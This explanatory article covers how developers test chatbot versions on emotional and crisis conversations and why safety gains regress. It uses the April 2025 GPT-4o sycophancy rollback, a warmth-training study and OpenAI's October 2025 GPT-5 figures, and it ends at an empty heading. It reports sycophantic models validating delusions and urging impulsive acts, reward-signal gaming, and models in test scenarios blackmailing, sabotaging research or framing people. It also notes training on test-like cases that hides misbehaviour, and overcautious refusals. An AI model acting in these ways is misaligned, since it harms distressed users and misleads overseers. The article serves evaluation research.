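# How new AI model versions are compared on emotional conversations, and why improvements can regress

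## How model versions are tested on emotional conversations

Developers compare two versions of a chatbot on emotional conversations by giving both the same messages from users in distress and checking which one replies better. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce a reply. Developers change these models often, and a new version can do better overall but worse than an earlier one on some behaviour, which is called a regression. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so even a regression confined to rare conversations can affect many people.

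### Three kinds of sensitive conversation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) divides sensitive conversations into three kinds: those that show signs of psychosis or mania, of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or of unhealthy emotional reliance on the AI. It describes a retrained default model and gives sample replies for two of the three kinds.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. In OpenAI's sample, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The sample reply acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. A poor reply would treat the belief as true and ask for more detail about the aircraft.

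Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm may be indirect. For example, a user might write that they feel hopeless and hint that they may not be safe. A good reply takes the hint seriously, asks about it and gives a crisis line number, while a poor one offers a cheerful phrase and changes the subject.

Emotional reliance means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, not just enjoying a chat. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The chatbot thanks them, explains that it can add to what other people give but not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A poor reply would agree that people are disappointing and promise that the chatbot will always be there.

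The "mental health" category in OpenAI's score tables covers only isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Depression has no category of its own because OpenAI thought its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute form.

### A default model that keeps changing

Most people use a chatbot's default model, which often changes. The table shows the changes to ChatGPT's default model from August 2025, with dates from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, *ChatGPT release notes* and safety reports. "Instant" versions answer quickly, while "Thinking" versions reason at length first.

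| Date | Change | New name? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | Yes |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant updated for users in distress | No |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Yes |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant updated for style and tone | No |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, then an update two weeks later | Yes, then no |
| May and June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant updated twice | No |
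| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) and GPT-5.6 Luna (free) | Yes |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol (paid) and GPT-6 Luna (free) | Yes |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol becomes the default | Yes |

The last row comes from Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), a Spanish news report that also gives December 23 as the retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the old model called its replacement inferior. Such complaints are a reason to examine the replacement more closely, though users can also miss an old model that was pleasant but unsafe.

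Updates are harder for users to notice when the model's name stays the same. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*, covered the June update, which put a different model under the same name. Researchers therefore need the date as well as the name to know which version they tested.

Several of these updates were aimed at style, not safety. The February 2026 change was meant to make the tone more measured, one of the March changes cut teaser-like phrases at the end of replies, and the May change made answers easier to read. But tone matters a great deal to someone in distress, and training aimed at style can shift other behaviour. In June 2025, OpenAI released an update to another model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of replies. It withdrew the update less than a week later, after automated monitoring had picked up a rise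 in flagged content.

Behaviour can also change without any retraining. In January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A safety result applies only to the exact version and settings tested, so the developer has to repeat the tests after each update.

### The basic comparison

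Testing starts with a written policy that describes acceptable and unacceptable replies. OpenAI calls its detailed guides taxonomies. They describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the ideal and undesired responses, and outside mental health and safety experts review them. Without such a document, two graders could disagree about a reply simply because they applied different standards.

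Next the developer collects a challenge set, a fixed collection of conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's main collection, the Production Benchmarks, contains conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. Many have several rounds of messages, and they cover more than one language. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the conversations on sensitive topics are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models. The version under test therefore has to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong.

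Both versions then answer the same conversations under the same conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report (or "system card") for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, describes two of those conditions. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because the vast majority of people use the product that way. It also switched off system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks certain content or a router that passes a conversation to another model. The scores therefore describe the model's own behaviour, and these safeguards may prevent users of the full product from seeing some of the failures counted.

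Developers then grade the replies, mostly with an automated grader, a language model that judges another model's replies against the written policy. A challenge set may hold more than 1,000 conversations, too many for clinicians to read at every update. OpenAI's main score, not_unsafe, is the share of replies that do not break the company's content policy. If 900 of 1,000 replies pass, the score is 0.90. The failure rate, the share of replies judged to fall short, is one minus the score, or 10% in this case.

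An automated grader makes mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed 75% of the time with a different grader, one that looks for factual errors. When two versions are compared, some of this error cancels out, because a lenient grader scores both too high. It doesn't cancel out when the new version writes in a style that the grader favours. Even with a perfect grader, not_unsafe is a narrow measure, since a cold or useless reply can pass as long as it breaks no rule.

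The final step is to compare the scores and ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Treat the 1,000 conversations as a random sample of similar ones. For a score of 0.90, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or almost two percentage points in either direction. A drop from 0.90 to 0.89 would then say little, while a drop to 0.80 would be hard to put down to luck. The GPT-5 card sorts its results in this way. It compares the fast version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and finds lower scores in five categories. OpenAI put three of these down to noise, including the one for non-violent hate. The drops for threatening hate and exploitative sexual content were statistically significant. For the sexual content, OpenAI's researchers then read the replies and judged the violations to be of low severity, which no score would have revealed.

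### Why developers use hard cases

Early safety tests were mostly direct requests for forbidden content, and models learned to handle nearly all of them. A test is saturated when every recent model scores close to perfect on it. If an old version fails 4 of 1,000 easy prompts and its successor fails 2, the failure rate has halved, but the only evidence of improvement is a difference of two replies.

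OpenAI had added a second, harder set of "challenge" tests by February 2025, when it published the GPT-4.5 system card. In August 2025, the GPT-5 system card described the older standard set as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes. OpenAI said it would stop publishing those results and report the Production Benchmarks instead.

Harder tests leave room for scores to move in both directions, which makes a regression visible. But the developer picks the conversations for their difficulty, so a 10% failure rate on a challenge set does not mean that one distressed user in ten gets a bad reply. OpenAI repeatedly notes in its system cards that these error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true rate in ordinary use could be far lower, and it can't be calculated from the challenge set.

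Choosing conversations that the old version failed also biases the first comparison in favor of the new one. Models produce somewhat different replies each time they run, so the new version will pass some of these conversations even if it is no better in general. Part of a large early gain may therefore come from how the conversations were chosen. The bias shrinks in later comparisons, when the conversations were not chosen from either version's failures.

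Hard test sets can also become too easy to distinguish one version from the next. On the August 2026 card, three successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model scored a perfect 1.000 on hateful content. Developers respond by adding new material. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and conversations change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from separate system cards. It is safe to compare columns of the same table, because the developer has run the old and new versions on the same test.

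Most of this testing concerns emergencies. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that this emphasis had left a gap in knowledge about everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. To help fill it, the company released MentalHealthBench, an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's system card for the next month's models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers both MentalHealthBench and the older kind of test, which uses challenging prompts.

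### Tests before release and measurements in live use

The tests described so far are offline evaluations, which use prepared conversations and no live users. Their great advantage is that the developer can run them before release, repeat them, and give two versions exactly the same input. In the basic form, the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes, and OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply. Some newer methods use simulated users, which are language models that play a distressed person and react to the tested model's replies. Others use replay, in which a new model rewrites the last reply of a real past conversation.

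Online measurements estimate failures in live use. They often come from A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users over the same period. They capture the subjects real users bring up and how users' habits change when a model changes. However, a small A/B test may contain very few failures, because they are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that each kind of sensitive conversation involved well under 1% of weekly users, and only a fraction of those conversations go wrong.

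The GPT-5 card reports results from both methods for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 had 0.052 (lower is better), a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. They do not always agree, and OpenAI treats them as measuring different parts of safety. The offline tests are closer to a worst case, while the online figures describe ordinary use with wide margins of error.

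### Averages and category scores

A system card may list a dozen or more categories, which makes a single average tempting. The figures below are invented.

| Category | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful language | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Violence | 0.84 | 0.90 | +0.06 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.87 | +0.09 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.89 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
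| Emotional reliance | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.865 | 0.898 | +0.033 |

Five categories improve and the average rises by more than three points, but the failure rate for emotional reliance goes from 4% to 10%. An announcement based on the average would be accurate but would leave out the result that matters most to a lonely user. Weighting each category by how often it comes up in real use would reduce the effect of this result on the average even further, because sensitive conversations are rare.

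Real scores have followed the same pattern. The GPT-5.1 card of November 2025 gives results in thirteen categories. Their plain average rose from 0.910 for the October version of GPT-5 Instant to 0.922 for GPT-5.1 Instant, but the scores for mental health and emotional reliance both fell. OpenAI published the category scores and pointed out the declines.

A category score is an average over many conversations, so two versions can both score 0.90 on 1,000 conversations even though the new one has fixed 40 of the old failures and introduced 40 others. A paired comparison can detect the new failures by giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the ones where their results differ.

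## Why updates regress, and the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A paired comparison can show which replies got worse, but not why. The causes lie in how developers train each version. OpenAI has described one failed update in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Monday, April 28, it was withdrawing that version because it was sycophantic.

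According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such replies are especially dangerous for someone who is manic or delusional, and OpenAI acknowledged that they raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI published this account on May 2, three days after a shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

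### What changed in training

OpenAI starts each update from a model pre-trained on a large body of text. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or earlier models. During reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

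The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

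In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time. A user who believes their family is plotting against them may welcome a reply that agrees and be worse off a week later, but the rating won't reflect that harm.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users, with some tests on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process.

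OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a reward in training. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said the GPT-4o update's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these vague impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

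By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one.

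### Competing reward signals

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause a regression together. Suppose a user asks the model to confirm a delusion. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while an agreeable reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, each reply's reward is

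(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score.

Now suppose that two separate changes each raise the share of approval by 0.2, starting from zero. With either change alone, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The agreeable reply scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight, so with both changes it wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training begins to favour it. Testing each change alone would miss this, so the developer has to evaluate the finished combination with a test that can detect the behaviour in question.

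This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not report in either of its accounts that it had retrained the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation directly. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, researchers who suspect one part of the training normally run the training with and without that part, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The general mechanism is well known, however. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which discusses the April update, describes how a sycophantic model can exploit quirks in the people who rate its replies instead of giving better replies.

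### Training for warmth

A model can also become more agreeable without being rewarded for winning approval. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) showed this in a controlled experiment on five models, including GPT-4o. The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

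The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies and gave the original and warm versions the same questions from four tests with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

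The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
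| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. A message from a person with a delusion similarly combines a false belief with distress, but the stakes are much higher.

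Any extra training might damage a model, so the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' replies were shorter, and shorter replies had somewhat more errors, but the warm models' error rate was still 7.0 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

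The most worrying result for anyone comparing versions is that standard tests showed almost none of this regression. The warm models did about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse in general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.

When the researchers asked three of the models to be warmer through the system prompt alone, accuracy also tended to fall, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. This is a reason to repeat safety tests after edits like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026.

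The experiment provides limited evidence about emotional support. It used factual questions because their answers are easy to check, although Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs of the same problem in personal advice. Large developers also train models in more elaborate ways than having them imitate rewritten replies, which may reduce the effect. The cause is uncertain, but people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns a warm style from human writing may learn to do the same.

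### Whether warmth explains GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3

Two later updates to ChatGPT resemble this experiment. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) as more conversational than its earlier chat model, and it tuned GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) to use fewer caveats. Many caveats are padding, but others are useful warnings, such as that a belief is probably false or that a symptom needs a doctor. Training a model to use fewer caveats overall could remove these warnings too.

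The results for GPT-5.1 Instant fit this explanation, since its scores fell on mental health and emotional reliance while its average rose. Warmth training caused similarly selective damage in the experiment. But the system cards for the two models don't give a cause for the drop, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. GPT-5.1 Instant differed from its predecessor in other ways too, since it followed instructions better and could decide when to reason before replying. Following instructions better might itself do harm if a user in distress insists that the model agree.

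OpenAI could test the hypothesis by training two versions that differ only in conversational style and giving both the same challenge set. Outsiders can't do that, but they could at least measure whether a new version is warmer than the last. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) offers one approach. It analyses 300,000 real conversations and places Claude models on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic hopes such measurements will eventually help it connect differences between models to differences in their training.

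### Training that fits the test cases

Safety training can also raise a model's test scores without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional situations in which Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. These situations are far from emotional conversations, but any developer who finds a failure must also decide whether to train on examples that closely resemble the test.

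Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

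The training looks almost completely successful on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit of different situations. Anthropic had used this kind of training on the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

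Less similar examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. With these, the researchers matched the best earlier result using about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour on the original test rose to 19%.

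A developer could make the same mistake with a challenge set about suicide or delusions. If it trains a model on conversations much like those in the set, the model may learn to give a crisis line number whenever certain phrases appear. The score would improve, but a user who expresses despair indirectly might still get a poor reply. If the developer later adds indirect messages to the test, the next version will seem to have regressed, although the earlier version might have failed on them too. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test in this way makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

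Gaps in the training data cause similar failures. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, and the good behaviour did not reliably carry over to tasks that used software tools. The researchers think a model falls back on patterns from its original training text in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The problem remained at the end of 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

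The same safety training can have different results in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received the same final training but adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. So a developer that reuses its safety data on a new underlying model can't assume that the old behaviour will return.

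### Safety behaviour that later training does not rehearse

A language model stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, called weights. Training on a new task changes those weights, so an older behaviour can deteriorate if the new training contains no examples of it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, called rehearsal, is to mix examples of the old behaviour into the new training.

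Chatbot updates carry this risk because each one involves new post-training, according to OpenAI. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant was specially trained for conversations with users in distress, and GPT-5.1 Instant followed about a month later. If the newer model's training gave less weight to those conversations, some of the improvement could have been lost. This explanation is as speculative as the one about warmth, and both could be true.

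The experimental evidence on forgetting is less direct. Ibrahim and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuning can undo a model's guardrails. They included refusals in their training data to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and refusal rates held up. That fits the idea of rehearsal, but they did not train a comparison group without the refusals.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of early safety training last. They first trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, then put all four through reinforcement learning. The three versions kept their advantage, and the models continued to improve. This is good evidence that later training does not always erase earlier gains. But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it reinforced the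 same behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve.

A harder test would be to train the model extensively on another task, such as coding, and then recheck its safety. In a separate project on automating alignment training, Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It is therefore unclear how much forgetting contributes to regressions in released chatbots.

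### Cold replies and unnecessary refusals

A developer can overcorrect for sycophancy. A model that answered every mention of sadness with a refusal and a phone number could earn an excellent not_unsafe score. But it would be useless to someone who wanted to talk about a divorce, and a person with suicidal thoughts might end the conversation before accepting any help.

In the warmth experiment, the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, so a developer that looked only at errors would choose a cold version. But the experiment did not measure whether people in distress found the cold replies helpful. Anthropic acknowledges a related risk, that safety training might make models refuse more often, but does not say by how much.

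To detect this, the developer also needs conversations in which a good reply engages with the user, such as one with a grieving person or a novelist asking about depression. Suppose a new version cuts harmful replies from 60 to 20 in 1,000 risky conversations, but raises unnecessary refusals from 30 to 150 in 1,000 harmless ones. The first result alone would look like a clear improvement. With both, the developer has to weigh how serious each kind of failure is and how often each kind of conversation occurs.

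Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test whether either method preserves both qualities.

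## What the October 2025 percentages for GPT-5 measure

On October 3, 2025, five months after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, aimed at users in distress. On October 27, OpenAI announced that the update had reduced replies that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The announcement also contains figures as low as 39% for the same update, and test scores that imply a fall of about 95%.

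OpenAI measured the update in three ways. It estimated how often replies fell short in real conversations with ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged replies from the new version and GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on challenge sets of more than 1,000 conversations for each area.

| Area | Fall in live traffic (estimate) | Fall found by clinicians | Automated score, August to October | Fall in failure rate implied by the scores |
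|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | About 90% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94 to 95% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. For suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a relative reduction of about 61% ((23 − 9) / 23). The other two rows also use the more exact scores in OpenAI's system card addendum, which are 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance.

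OpenAI's headline range comes only from live traffic. It would have been 39 to 52% if it were based on the clinicians' results, and could have been 61 to 95% if it were based on the automated tests.

### Relative and absolute change

An absolute change is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points. A relative change divides that difference by the old rate. On the automated test for suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 14 points in absolute terms and by 61% in relative terms. For psychosis and mania they fell by 65 points, or about 90%. (That 65 has nothing to do with the 65% fall in live traffic, which is a relative change.)

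The gain for suicide looks smaller largely because the August version already passed 77% of the time. It started that high because OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new, and OpenAI had built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the August version started much lower and had more room to improve.

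OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for live traffic before or after the update, so the 65% fall does not show how common failures still are. If 10% of replies in these conversations fell short in August, 3,500 in every 100,000 still did in October. If the August rate was 0.1%, only 35 in every 100,000 still fell short. The announcement is compatible with both, although the higher rate would be a serious continuing problem and the lower rate would mean that failures were rare.

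Later announcements also leave out the underlying scores. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but doesn't give the rate before or after. If the share of safe responses rose by half its earlier value, it could have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It can't have started above 67%, because the result would then exceed 100%. On this reading, the earlier system failed at least a third of these difficult tests.

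### The choice of baseline

The live and automated figures compare the October update with the August 15 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The older baseline makes the clinicians' lower figures harder to explain.

In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 such replies, GPT-5 would have given fewer than 75 in August. A further 65% reduction would leave about 26. That would be a total reduction of at least 74% from GPT-4o, but the clinicians found a reduction of 39%.

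This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the same kind of conversation and the same standard both times, which OpenAI did not confirm. The August version may also have been worse than GPT-4o on the conversations the clinicians read. But if GPT-5 was already an improvement in August, the clinicians' older baseline should have produced a larger fall than the other two methods found, and their fall was smaller. Differences in the conversations and graders probably explain more of the gap than the baseline does.

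### Different conversations

The clinicians and the automated grader both assessed conversations that OpenAI considered challenging. The live estimates cover what users actually wrote, although OpenAI describes the mental health estimate as covering challenging conversations too. If an update fixes the easy failures but not the hard ones, the failure rate will fall by a smaller percentage on a difficult test than in ordinary use.

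The difficulty of the conversations could explain why the clinicians' figures are below the live ones. It can't explain why the automated results for psychosis and emotional reliance, which also come from difficult conversations, show the largest falls. The selection method probably matters here, because choosing conversations that earlier models failed exaggerates the first gain.

Changes outside the model may also have affected the live figures. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI says it observed the 65% reduction as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model". That figure therefore reflects the whole product, unlike the automated scores, which measure only the model.

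It is also unclear whether OpenAI ran the two versions side by side in an A/B test or compared traffic before and after the update. In a before-and-after comparison, a change in what users talk about could raise or lower the percentage even if the model stayed the same.

### Different graders

OpenAI says its taxonomies help it train the model and track its performance. A model trained to meet a standard should do well when a grader applies the same standard. That is a legitimate aim of training, but clinicians using their own judgement may still object to replies that satisfy the policy.

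Grading errors can also shrink an improvement. Suppose an update cuts truly poor replies from 40% to 8%, a fall of 80%, but the grader misjudges 15% of replies, good and bad alike. The measured failure rates are then

old version: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.43

new version: 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.92 × 0.15 ≈ 0.21

and the fall appears to be only 52%. Most of the new version's apparent failures are good replies that the grader marked down. The numbers are invented, but two graders with different error rates could report very different percentages for the same improvement.

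OpenAI could measure how much the grader matters by having clinicians judge both GPT-5 versions on the automated challenge sets. The baseline and conversations would then be the same for the clinicians and the automated grader, so any remaining gap between their results would come from the grading.

The measures are closest for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians found a 52% fall in failures, the automated scores in the announcement imply 61%, and the live estimate is 65%. The addendum's separate tests on self-harm intent and self-harm instructions imply falls of 47% and 44%. The update probably cut failures in difficult conversations about suicide by roughly half. The estimates for psychosis and mania run from 39% to about 90%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

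An MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT use with OpenAI also found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Some results were worse after the update. In the addendum, the extremism score fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925, which could easily be chance. On a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. Ibrahim and colleagues saw factual errors increase when they trained models to be warmer, but a three-point rise on one test is weak evidence that the same thing happened here.

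### What counts as a failure

OpenAI's live figures count replies that "do not fully comply" with desired behaviour under its taxonomies, which is a much wider category than harmful replies. A kind reply to a user who feels hopeless might fall short if it doesn't mention a crisis line, and one that encourages the user's despair would too.

OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by severity, and the same percentage could result from very different improvements. Suppose that 90 of 100 failing replies are mildly flawed and 10 are dangerous. An update that fixes 65 of the mild ones and none of the dangerous ones reduces failures by 65%. An update that fixes all 10 dangerous replies and 55 mild ones is far more valuable, but it also reduces failures by 65%.

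The automated scores are also ambiguous. In the announcement, OpenAI describes the 92% for mental health as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behaviors". In the addendum, it reports what appears to be the same result as a not_unsafe score of 0.926. A useless reply can pass that test, so the share of good replies may be lower than 92%.

The scores for suicide and self-harm do not match in this way. The August version scored 77% in the announcement but 0.874 and 0.805 on the two tests in the addendum. An average of those two scores could not be as low as 77%, so the 77% must come from a different test or a stricter standard. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

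Whether a reply is desirable is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AIs to people ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer's columnist doubted that inviting a dependent user to compliment the chatbot was a good way to reduce the dependence. The reply is a success by OpenAI's standard, but a grader who shared the columnist's view might count it as a failure.

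### Questions to ask about a percentage

A percentage improvement is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline version, the conversations covered, what counts as a failure and the margin of error. The table covers these points for the October results.

| | Live traffic | Clinicians | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 of August 15 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 15 |
| Conversations | Real use | Challenging; 507 to 677 replies per area | Challenging; more than 1,000 per area |
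| A failure is | A reply that does not fully comply with the taxonomies | A reply that clinicians judge undesired | A reply that the grader judges non-compliant |
| Failure rate before the update | Not published | Not published | 23 to 73% |
| Margin of error | Not published | Not published | Can be estimated from the size of the test |

For the automated test on suicide and self-harm, the estimate works as follows. The new failure rate is 9/23 of the old one, or about 0.39. With 1,000 conversations per version, the standard error of the natural logarithm of that ratio is

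√[(1 − 0.23) / (1,000 × 0.23) + (1 − 0.09) / (1,000 × 0.09)] ≈ 0.116.

This gives a 95% range of about 0.31 to 0.49 for the ratio, so the 61% fall could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both versions answered the same conversations, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower range. Either range would account only for chance in which conversations are in the test, not for mistakes by the grader.

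Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the uncertainty range for the live figures, because the company did not say how many failing replies it found. If it had found 100 in one sample and 35 in another of the same size, the 65% fall would have a range of about 49 to 76%. With 20 and 7, the range would be about 17 to 85%. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

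### How many people the figures concern

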